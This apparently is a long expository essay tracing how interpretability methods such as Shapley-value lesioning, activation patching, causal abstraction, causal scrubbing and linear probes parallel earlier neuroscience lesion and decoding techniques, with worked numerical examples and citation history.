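Neurologists can't choose where a patient's stroke falls, but a large group of patients has many combinations of damage. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* (2020) used MSA to study patients who ignore one side of space. The players were 11 bundles of nerve fibres and the rest of the brain. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (Toba, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) applied MSA to problems with movement.

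In such data, areas fed by the same artery tend to be damaged together, so an area with no role in a skill can look essential because its neighbour has one. To find out how badly this distorts the results, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, combined the real lesions of 581 patients with scores for a made-up skill. They divided the brain into 41 areas, chose one or two as the source of the skill, and calculated each patient's score from the damage there. Then they checked which areas each method identified.

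Lesion-symptom mapping, a standard method, takes one area at a time and compares patients with and without damage to it. MSA analyzes all areas jointly, and so does a machine learning method called MAPP, which measures how much worse its predictions get without information about an area. The table gives the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not.

| Invented source of the skill | Lesion-symptom mapping | MAPP | MSA |
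|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing damage | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded damage | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas that back each other up, all-or-nothing | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas that back each other up, graded | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Two areas that work together, graded | 33 | 53 | 59 |

Correcting for the total size of each patient's lesion raised the standard method's score from 48% to 71% in the first case. The joint methods did better throughout the table, but they lost their near-perfect scores when two areas contributed in proportion to their damage, which is probably closer to real strokes. For one such pair of areas, both suspected of a role in neglect, MSA scored only 33%, against 29% for the standard method. But MSA gave only about 20% of the credit to the wrong areas, while the standard method misplaced 89%.

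These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the joint methods, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained each one in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result, which requires already knowing the right answer. They also cite an earlier comparison of thirteen methods that found no clear advantage for joint ones.

### The Space Invaders network

Researchers can lesion an artificial network as many times as they have time for. Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a network evolved to play *Space Invaders*, which had 19 neurons and 51 connections and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They estimated each neuron's Shapley value from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 ranked first, although removing it alone had barely affected the score.

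Most of that value came from the neuron's connection to itself, which single cuts had already picked out. A second connection, from input neuron −4 to neuron 0, had a large negative Shapley value, even though cutting it alone did neither harm nor good.

The wiring explains both results. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0 inhibits itself through a self-connection. If only the self-connection is removed, neuron 0 overwhelms the other outputs and the player stands still. If the connection from neuron −4 is removed too, neuron 0 stays quiet and the score recovers. This is a Sprague effect, like the one in cats whose second lesion reversed the effects of the first. Removing neuron 0 entirely looked harmless because it cuts both connections at once.

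To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction term. They took the Shapley value of two parts treated as a single player and subtracted the value each part has when the other is missing:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i\,|\,j\text{ removed}} - \phi_{j\,|\,i\text{ removed}}$$

For units A and B in the opening example, the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because either can replace the other. If the task needed both, the term would be 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Neuron 0's two connections had the strongest positive interaction in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive term "net-synergy" and note that information theorists define synergy differently.

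Whether neuron 0 is the most important neuron depends on what one wants to know. The single lesion shows that the otherwise intact network works without it. The Shapley value averages over networks that have lost many parts at once, and most of those networks never arise in normal use. It was useful here because it led the researchers to a mechanism they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Neuron Shapley

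In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) presented "a new framework" for measuring how much each neuron contributes to a deep network. They mainly studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed filters by mean ablation, without retraining the network afterwards.

No computer could test every combination of 17,216 filters, so they estimated the values in three steps:

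1. They drew a random order and removed the filters one by one from the intact network, recording how much accuracy changed at each removal. Averaged over many random orders, a filter's change approaches its Shapley value.
2. They stopped each run once accuracy fell below a threshold, and counted the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that run. This made the calculation nearly ten times faster.
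3. They kept a margin of error for every filter and went on sampling only those that might or might not belong in the top 100. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to try next. On a smaller network it cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

Inception-v3 relied heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 at random made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared the method with single lesions, on the narrower task of finding the filters that the network needs to recognise one kind of object, such as a zebra. Removing the filters with high Shapley values did more damage than removing those chosen by single lesions, which is better evidence for the method than the comparison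 with random filters.

Negative Shapley values also helped identify filters to remove. In a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces, deleting the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original test photographs.

### The same formula twice

Ghorbani and Zou write the Shapley value in a form that looks different from the one used in MSA:

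$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

This formula sums over sets instead of orders. A given set *S* comes before unit *i*, with all other units after it, in |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)! of the *n*! orders. Dividing that count by *n*! gives the weight in the formula, so the two versions always agree. Researchers differ in how they estimate the value and on what scale.

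| | MSA | Neuron Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Neurons, brain areas, connections | Filters in image networks |
| Removal | Cooling, lasers, strokes, cut connections | Mean ablation |
| Untested combinations | A predictor fills them in, or the researcher samples orders | Sampled orders, stopped early and aimed at the top filters |
| Scale | Up to about 100 parts in the version for stroke data | 17,216 filters |

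The sampling of orders was also already known in neuroscience by 2009, the year of the paper that Rozemberczki and colleagues credit with first proposing it for games in general. For details of their own sampling, Fakhar and Hilgetag refer readers to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), by the five inventors of MSA.

*Neuron Shapley* has 46 references, none of them to work by Keinan, Ruppin or Hilgetag. The only earlier use of the Shapley value on neurons that Ghorbani and Zou mention is a 2018 study on pruning small networks. They claim to have the first algorithm that can efficiently handle arbitrarily large models, and nothing in the MSA papers contradicts that, but the idea of treating a network's units as players and lesioning them in combination was already 16 years old.

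By the definitions used here, MSA is an uncited precedent. Machine learning researchers could have seen it, since Keinan and colleagues published in *Neural Computation*, a journal that had also carried well-known work by LeCun and Hinton. One of them, Eytan Ruppin, soon took the approach into machine learning. *Feature selection via coalitional game theory* (Cohen, Dror and Ruppin, 2007) used Shapley values to choose a model's inputs, and cited the MSA papers of 2004 and 2006. But Ghorbani and Zou also had an obvious route to the idea that required no neuroscience. In 2019 they had used the same formula to value the examples in a training set, and they could then apply it to neurons. No testimony shows whether they had come across MSA.

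The neuroscientists Fakhar and Hilgetag cited *Neuron Shapley* in 2022 as one of several ways to reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values, but they did not comment on who had the idea first.

### Language models

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) is the clearest link between the two lines of work. It cites both, and Hilgetag, one of MSA's inventors, is a coauthor. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied MSA to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight subnetworks called experts and uses two of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

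Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by only 14%, but removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero.

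The experiments in *Neuron Shapley* covered image networks and scored each with a single number, but Ghorbani and Zou said the method would work on other architectures and with any performance score. Dixit and colleagues' criticism that it "lacks generality across architectures or output types" therefore describes the experiments more fairly than the method. MSA adds a value for every element of an output, such as each pixel of a generated image.

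*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the formula for a different purpose. It assigns Shapley values to attention heads, and cites Shapley and SHAP, a popular 2017 method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, for the calculation. The players are inputs to a small classifier that predicts whether the language model will answer correctly. A high value therefore shows that a head's activity helps predict whether the answer will be correct, but the model might do just as well without that head.

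*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads for pruning by an approximate Shapley value that leaves out interactions among three or more heads. It calculates the scores from how varied the heads' attention patterns are, separately and together, so it too can rank a head without first removing it.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is closer to the lesion tradition, though it calls its method "head attribution". Ablating one head at a time suggested that many heads jointly carry information from an image to the text. The researchers therefore estimated each head's contribution by ablating different combinations of heads, 75% of them at a time. They also tried other proportions, and needed fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour when each test ablated more than half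 of the heads.

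## Swapping activity between two runs of a network

Ablation can show that a network depends on a unit, but not what the unit contributes. An attention head might carry a person's name, or it might only supply a constant that later layers rely on, and removing it would do damage either way. Researchers use activation patching to distinguish these cases. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and copy the unit's activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the answer for the first input, the unit carries information about the difference. Between 2020 and 2022, machine learning researchers published this method, or close variants of it, under five other names.

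### One patch, step by step

Suppose a language model has to continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to". The sensible next word is "Anna". In an altered version Anna does the handing, so the answer becomes "Tom". Let the score *m* be the model's logit for "Anna" minus its logit for "Tom". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save all its activations. The score is 3.
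2. Run it on the altered input. The score is −1.
3. Run it on the altered input again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the saved clean value and let the later layers carry on as usual. The score is now 2.

The two inputs are 4 points apart, and the patch has recovered 3 of them:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 75\%$$

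The numerator is the unit's *indirect effect*. If *x* is the clean input, *x′* the altered one, and *z*(*x*) the value that unit *z* takes on the clean input, then

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x' \mid do(z = z(x))\big) - m(x')$$

where *do* means that the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the network compute it. Mueller and colleagues give a general version, with the sign reversed, in which the new value can come from anywhere. If it is zero or an average, the formula describes ablation.

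The percentages for different units need not add up to 100, because patching, like lesioning a single unit, is affected by units that can substitute for each other. If two heads each carry the name and either is enough, patching either one from the clean run into the altered run closes the whole gap, but patching either one in the other direction has no effect. If the task needs both heads, the results are reversed, so patching in both directions can distinguish the two cases.

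### From drug trials to language models

The idea of an indirect effect comes from the statistics of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated it in 2001 with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The indirect effect is the part of the drug's total effect that passes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a *mediator*.

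Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the neurons and attention heads of a language model as mediators. They studied gender bias in versions of GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model put the probability of "he" at 3.1% and of "she" at 22.4%, a ratio *y* of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and gave the neuron the value it takes for "man":

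$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\; z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},\; z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1$$

The reverse experiment, with "man" in the text and the neuron held at its "nurse" value, measures the direct effect. Both effects are averaged over many sentences. A drug trial can only estimate such effects by comparing groups, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But an experimenter can run a model on the same sentence as many times as they like.

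In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on one set of sentences as changing all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads seem to have done little to duplicate or amplify one another's effects here.

Vig and colleagues cite Pearl and earlier work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. Language model researchers thus borrowed activation patching from another field.

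### Swaps that test an algorithm

Also in April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts described the same operation as an *interchange intervention* in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They cite Vig and colleagues, who used the swap to measure how much of an effect passes through a unit. Geiger and colleagues instead used it to test whether the network was running a particular algorithm.

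The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. An algorithm can solve every case by working out and storing the relation between the two nouns, then reversing the result if the sentences contain "not". If a network stores the noun relation at some location, copying in the activation from a sentence pair with the opposite relation should flip the network's answer, and copying from a pair with the same relation should leave it unchanged.

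Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations in the language model BERT, used a random sample of swaps to pick the most promising one, and then tried every pair among their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. The predictions did not hold for the whole set, but they held without exception inside four subsets, the largest with 98 examples. Chance would almost never produce subsets of that size, so the match is real, but it covers a small part of the task. Geiger and colleagues claimed only that the model "partially embeds" the algorithm. They had not searched all the locations exhaustively, so larger matches may exist.

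Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts developed this kind of test into a theory called *causal abstraction*. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they built on proposals that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern had made in 2019 about when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. Let *L* be the network, *H* the simpler algorithm, and $\tau$ a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i*,

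$$\tau\big(L_i(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}(x)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

Experimenters usually don't know $\tau$ for the inner steps. Swaps don't require it, because the experimenter can take the replacement from the same second input in both the network and the algorithm without knowing how the network encodes it. With swaps, however, experimenters normally compare only the final outputs and report how often they agree. An algorithm can score 100% and still contain steps with no counterpart in the network, provided those steps never affect the answer.

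### Causal tracing, path patching and a misplaced credit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact. The paper is usually called ROME, after the editing method it introduced. Its *causal tracing* uses the three runs described above, but the altered input is the original sentence with random noise added to the words for its subject. For a sentence about the Space Needle, the noise stops the model from predicting "Seattle", and restoring activations one at a time shows which of them recover that prediction.

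The noise is the main difference from Vig's method. It means the researcher doesn't have to write a matching second sentence, but it can push the model into states that no real text produces. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* adds that noise may have no effect on an activation that is much larger than the noise.

In *path patching*, the experimenter changes only what one component passes to another and holds the remaining routes at their original values. An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the unit, so it can't show which later component used the information. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the name in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where they worked backwards from GPT-2's output to find the heads that complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They found that four heads in the middle of the model pass later heads information about which name to ignore,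 mostly its position in the sentence. The resulting circuit did better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest of their tests.

Many newcomers learned about patching from an online guide that Neel Nanda published in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that the guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied it to neural networks two years earlier. The guide also classed activation patching, but not the ROME paper, as mechanistic interpretability.

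The ROME paper borrowed mediation analysis from Vig and colleagues and cites them for it. Yonatan Belinkov was an author of both papers. The misattribution first appeared in a summary of the field for beginners.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method intended as a single test of a complete explanation of a network's behaviour. Researchers work out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then swap all of them at once.

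Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and the hypothesis is that unit A encodes whether the first exceeds 3, unit B encodes whether the second does, and the output depends only on whether either is true. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should be replaceable by its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis should be replaceable by its value on any input. The procedure works back from the output to the input, drawing a random permitted replacement at each step. It draws separately for each path through the network, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is correct and complete, the network should perform as well as before.

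Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced, using an explanation its researchers had already worked out by hand. Two less detailed versions of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the full version preserved 72%. The standard account of "induction" heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time, preserved only 35%. Several rounds of corrections raised this to 86%.

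A high score doesn't guarantee a true explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a unit detects. An explanation that leaves out a harmful part of the network may score too well, because scrambling that part improves the network's performance. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later regretted thinking the percentages had a clear meaning. He also wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later.

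Causal scrubbing clearly resembles causal abstraction. In both methods, a researcher pairs the network with a simpler algorithm, swaps in activations from other inputs, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm implies. The causal scrubbing post discusses the ROME paper and acknowledges Wang's work as a strong inspiration, but it does not cite Geiger. In an online discussion, one reader suggested that this might be another case of rediscovery. Someone replied on behalf of the team that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

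If the reply is accurate, this was not an independent reinvention. The reply warrants some caution because it came in response to a charge of duplicated effort, but it also conceded the missing citation. A reader with only the original post would have found that it didn't cite a precedent and might well have guessed the wrong reason.

The claim of an important difference also holds up fairly well. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that a hypothesis can pass either test and fail the other. Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that should leave the algorithm unchanged, whereas Geiger's test includes swaps that should flip the answer. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters always passes causal scrubbing, because it permits no swaps. But causal scrubbing can expose errors that Geiger's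 test would miss, because it makes separate draws for each route. Garriga-Alonso had helped to develop causal scrubbing, and the comparison thanks Geiger for feedback, so the two groups were in contact by June 2023 at the latest.

### When a patch finds the wrong place

A network may spread a variable over many units, so there is no single unit to patch. Researchers then look for a *direction*, a fixed mixture of units, and swap only the amount of activity along it. They often search by computer for the direction whose swap changes the output most. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason.

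For example, a network could have three hidden units that take the values (*x*, 0, *x*) on input *x*, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is then always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0.

For *x* = 1, the activity is (1, 0, 1). We can patch in the activity for *x* = −1 along an equal mixture of the first two units. Their average is 0.5 in the first run and −0.5 in the second, so the patch subtracts 1 from each and produces (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, as if the patch had found where the network stores *x*. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output. The patch carried information from the first unit to the output through the second, a route the network never normally uses.

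Makelov and his coauthors found such a direction in GPT-2 on the task Wang and colleagues had studied. It was in a layer that Wang's team had not marked as important. Makelov and his coauthors suggest checking for this problem by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore, then patching again. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, and the effect disappears.

They also connected the illusion with a puzzling result from 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the layers highlighted by causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit to change a stored fact. If an edit can work through a dormant route, successfully changing a fact at a layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

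In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since explanations that everybody would find intuitive and desirable can also meet it. They also argued that the cases found in real models were artefacts of how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. They did not dispute the arithmetic of the toy example. The disagreement is about how often the problem arises in practice, and the original paper also included a direction that passed its check, in a location where the circuit analysis had led Makelov's team to expect one. The safest lesson for users of the method seems to be that a patch along a learned direction is much better evidence when other evidence already implicates the same location.

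### Replaying activity in a brain

Neuroscientists cannot copy a brain's state from one moment to another, but they can partly approximate this. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* lists optogenetics, which uses light to activate genetically modified neurons, among the interventions that reveal causes in the brain. Optogenetics resembles patching when the experimenter chooses which neurons to activate based on what they did on an earlier occasion.

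In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues arranged for neurons in a mouse's hippocampus to become sensitive to light if they were active while the mouse was learning to fear a chamber. When they later shone light on those neurons in a different, harmless chamber, the mouse froze. Activity from one situation had produced its behaviour in another. Vig and Geiger used the same logic eight years later in activation patching.

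The procedure is much cruder, however, because the light makes the marked neurons fire without reproducing how strongly each fired the first time, and it leaves the ongoing activity of the other neurons in place. Researchers also cannot measure an equivalent of the 75% in the example above, because they cannot put the mouse through the same moment twice. The two fields share the idea but little of the method. There is no sign that either took the idea from the other, since both of the 2020 papers refer to Pearl for their account of causes.

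### Attempts at a common framework

Millière and Buckner call the lack of a shared vocabulary for these methods "rather unfortunate", and two groups have tried to supply one. Mueller and colleagues describe the whole family as mediation analysis, in which methods differ in what they treat as the mediator (a neuron, an attention head, a direction) and how they search for it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, also cover activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and causal scrubbing, but they treat these methods, and mediation analysis itself, as special cases of causal abstraction. The two proposals are compatible, since the first sorts methods by where they intervene and the second by what would make the resulting explanation correct.

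Researchers have collaborated more readily than they have agreed on terms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has Geiger, Nanda, Bau from the ROME paper, Arthur Conmy from the path patching paper and Garriga-Alonso from causal scrubbing among its co-authors.

Researchers have also begun to compare the competing methods on the same benchmark, which has separate tests for finding the components that perform a task and for finding where a model represents a given variable. The best methods for finding components were those that use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches and those that learn which components to switch off. Supervised methods, which learn a direction from examples where the variable's value is known, were best at locating variables.

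## Reading variables out of activity: brain decoders and probes

An experimenter who wants to patch a variable first has to find it. One way is to record activity under different conditions and train a simple model to tell the conditions apart. Neuroscientists call this model a decoder, and machine learning researchers call it a probe. If the model does well on recordings it was not trained on, the activity carries information about the condition. Researchers in both fields have published warnings that this does not show that the network uses the information, and that the model's weights do not show which units carry it.

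### Training and testing a decoder

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, illustrate the method with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer in a brain scanner looks at stripes in one of two orientations over many trials. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The analysis has three steps:

1. Record the response of every voxel on every trial.
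2. Choose the voxels to analyse, for example those in the primary visual cortex (V1).
3. Treat each trial as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Train a linear classifier to separate the two orientations on part of the data, and count how often it is right on the rest. Repeat until each part has served as the test set.

James Haxby and colleagues used a simpler version in 2001. They split the data in half and checked whether patterns for the same kind of object were more alike across the halves than patterns for different kinds. They found information about faces in the visual pathway even when they excluded the fusiform face area, which others had interpreted as a specialised face module. Averaging activity over a whole region would have hidden this information. *Canonical template tracking* lists Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong's 2005 work among the other early studies that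 made decoding popular.

In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes for the layers of artificial networks. Yossi Adi and colleagues soon used probes to test sentence representations for simple properties such as sentence length and word order. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early studies of language models found local features of the text in the lower layers, as vision researchers had found in image networks.

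Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, give a typical example. They fed the language model LLaMA-7B 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false, and recorded the activations *x* of each attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a probe with weights $\theta$ on four fifths of the pairs:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

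Many heads did no better than chance on the remaining pairs, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Probes identified true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model produced them.

The brain and language model experiments use the same procedure and differ only in whether the classifier is trained on brain measurements or network activations. Neuroscientists had taken their classifiers from machine learning, so machine learning researchers could think of training one on a network's activations without reading brain imaging papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace probing in language research to about 2016 and do not list brain decoding among its sources. Brain decoding came first, but both methods probably come from standard statistics.

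### How much the probe does by itself

A flexible enough probe can learn a task on its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many probes in badly designed experiments appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. Such labels have no linguistic structure, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The useful measure is the gap between the two scores:

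$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the control task provides little evidence about the network. A probe with a lower part-of-speech score of 95% would provide much more if it scored only 70% on the control task.

The risk of memorising is one reason for keeping probes linear. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that a linear probe tests whether information is in an easily readable format as well as whether it is present. The signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to identify an object, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later in the visual system a linear decoder is enough, which suggests that the next group of neurons could also read the information easily. However, a network may also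 use information that no linear probe can find.

### Information that is present but not used

Ritchie and colleagues call the usual interpretation of these experiments the "decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers seldom know what information their classifier uses.

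Their main example is V1, one of the best understood parts of the brain. Its cells encode orientation and are arranged in columns, and decoders can recover orientation from scans of it. But voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns, so the decoder may instead rely on slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, on unevenness in V1's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the picture. So even where the brain does represent a variable, a decoder may recover it from something else.

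Decoders recover the direction of motion better from V1 than from area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialized for motion.

Researchers can also compare decoding with behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the category of a picture was decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the picture. They compare this result with two 2021 studies of language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's representations and measured how much its predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on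 a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give these ideas separate names. A neural response is *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about it, which they measure as a share of the feature's total uncertainty, and *functional* if later processing uses it. They also describe how a decoder can find the wrong variable. If ripe apples are red and unripe ones green, a response to colour will pass every test for a response to ripeness unless the tests include apples that are green when ripe.

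Decoding can still be useful despite these problems. Ritchie and colleagues mention experiments in which attention or expectation changed how well orientation could be decoded from V1. Those experiments show that attention and expectation affect early visual processing, whichever signal the decoder used.

### Why a decoder's weights are not a map

A decoder assigns a weight to each voxel, electrode or unit, but a large weight does not necessarily show where the signal is. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on the weights to locate the signal might cut the wrong tissue.

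Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first picks up a signal of interest *s* plus a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers *s* exactly. Its weights, $w = (1, -1)$, have the same magnitude for both channels, although the second contains no signal.

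Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, because they specify how to extract the signal. They call the strength of the signal in each channel its *pattern*, which here is (1, 0). To get from one to the other, let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the channels, which records how strongly each varies and how they vary together, and let $\hat{s} = w\cdot x$ be the decoder's output. For a single signal, the pattern is

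$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

For several signals at once, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$. If *s* and *d* are uncorrelated, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, the example works out as follows:

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

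The decoder's output is *s*, so dividing by its variance $\sigma_s^2$ gives (1, 0).

The irrelevant channel can get the larger weight. In a second example, two conditions differ only in the first channel, where their averages are 1.5 and −1.5. The first channel correlates with the condition at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92. The formula again gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

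Filter and pattern point in the same direction only when the channels are uncorrelated, which they rarely are in brain recordings. The correction also depends on the decoder, since a decoder that has extracted the wrong signal will yield that signal's pattern. The raw weights may mislead less often than these examples suggest, because in simulations based on recordings from the surface of the brain, channels without signal seldom got large weights.

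Haufe and colleagues cite a precedent for the idea, a 2005 paper in which Lucas Parra and colleagues asked which pattern best reconstructs the recordings from the decoder's output. Haufe and colleagues show that the answer is the same formula. The correction spread quickly among neuroscientists. The paper by Haufe and colleagues won the journal *NeuroImage*'s award for the best paper of 2014, and the software package MNE-Python now includes the calculation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it as a routine step before comparing brain regions.

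### The same distinction in language models

Researchers *steer* a language model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. To make a model more truthful, for instance, they can add either the weights of a probe for truth or the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

Li and colleagues compared the two directions in LLaMA-7B. They scored the model's answers on whether they were both truthful and informative, and chose the best steering strength separately for each direction. The last column gives how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

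| Direction added | Score (%) | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The difference of means gained far more, though it also disturbed the model more than four times as much as the probe weights did.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained why a trained probe and the difference of means give different directions. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, a trained probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The difference of means does not tilt, so it stays closer to the direction the model uses. Haufe and colleagues had made the same argument about filters and patterns.

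The mathematics matches too. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. If that covariance is the same for both classes, the best linear probe is $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The total covariance is $\Sigma_x = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top}$, where $\pi$ is the share of examples in one class. Multiplying the two gives

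$$\Sigma_x w = \Delta\mu + c\,\Delta\mu, \qquad c = \pi(1-\pi)\,(\Delta\mu\cdot w)$$

Here *c* is a single number, so the Haufe correction turns the ideal probe into the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark worked in reverse, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance to get a better classifier. They proved that with unlimited data a standard trained probe would find the same direction.

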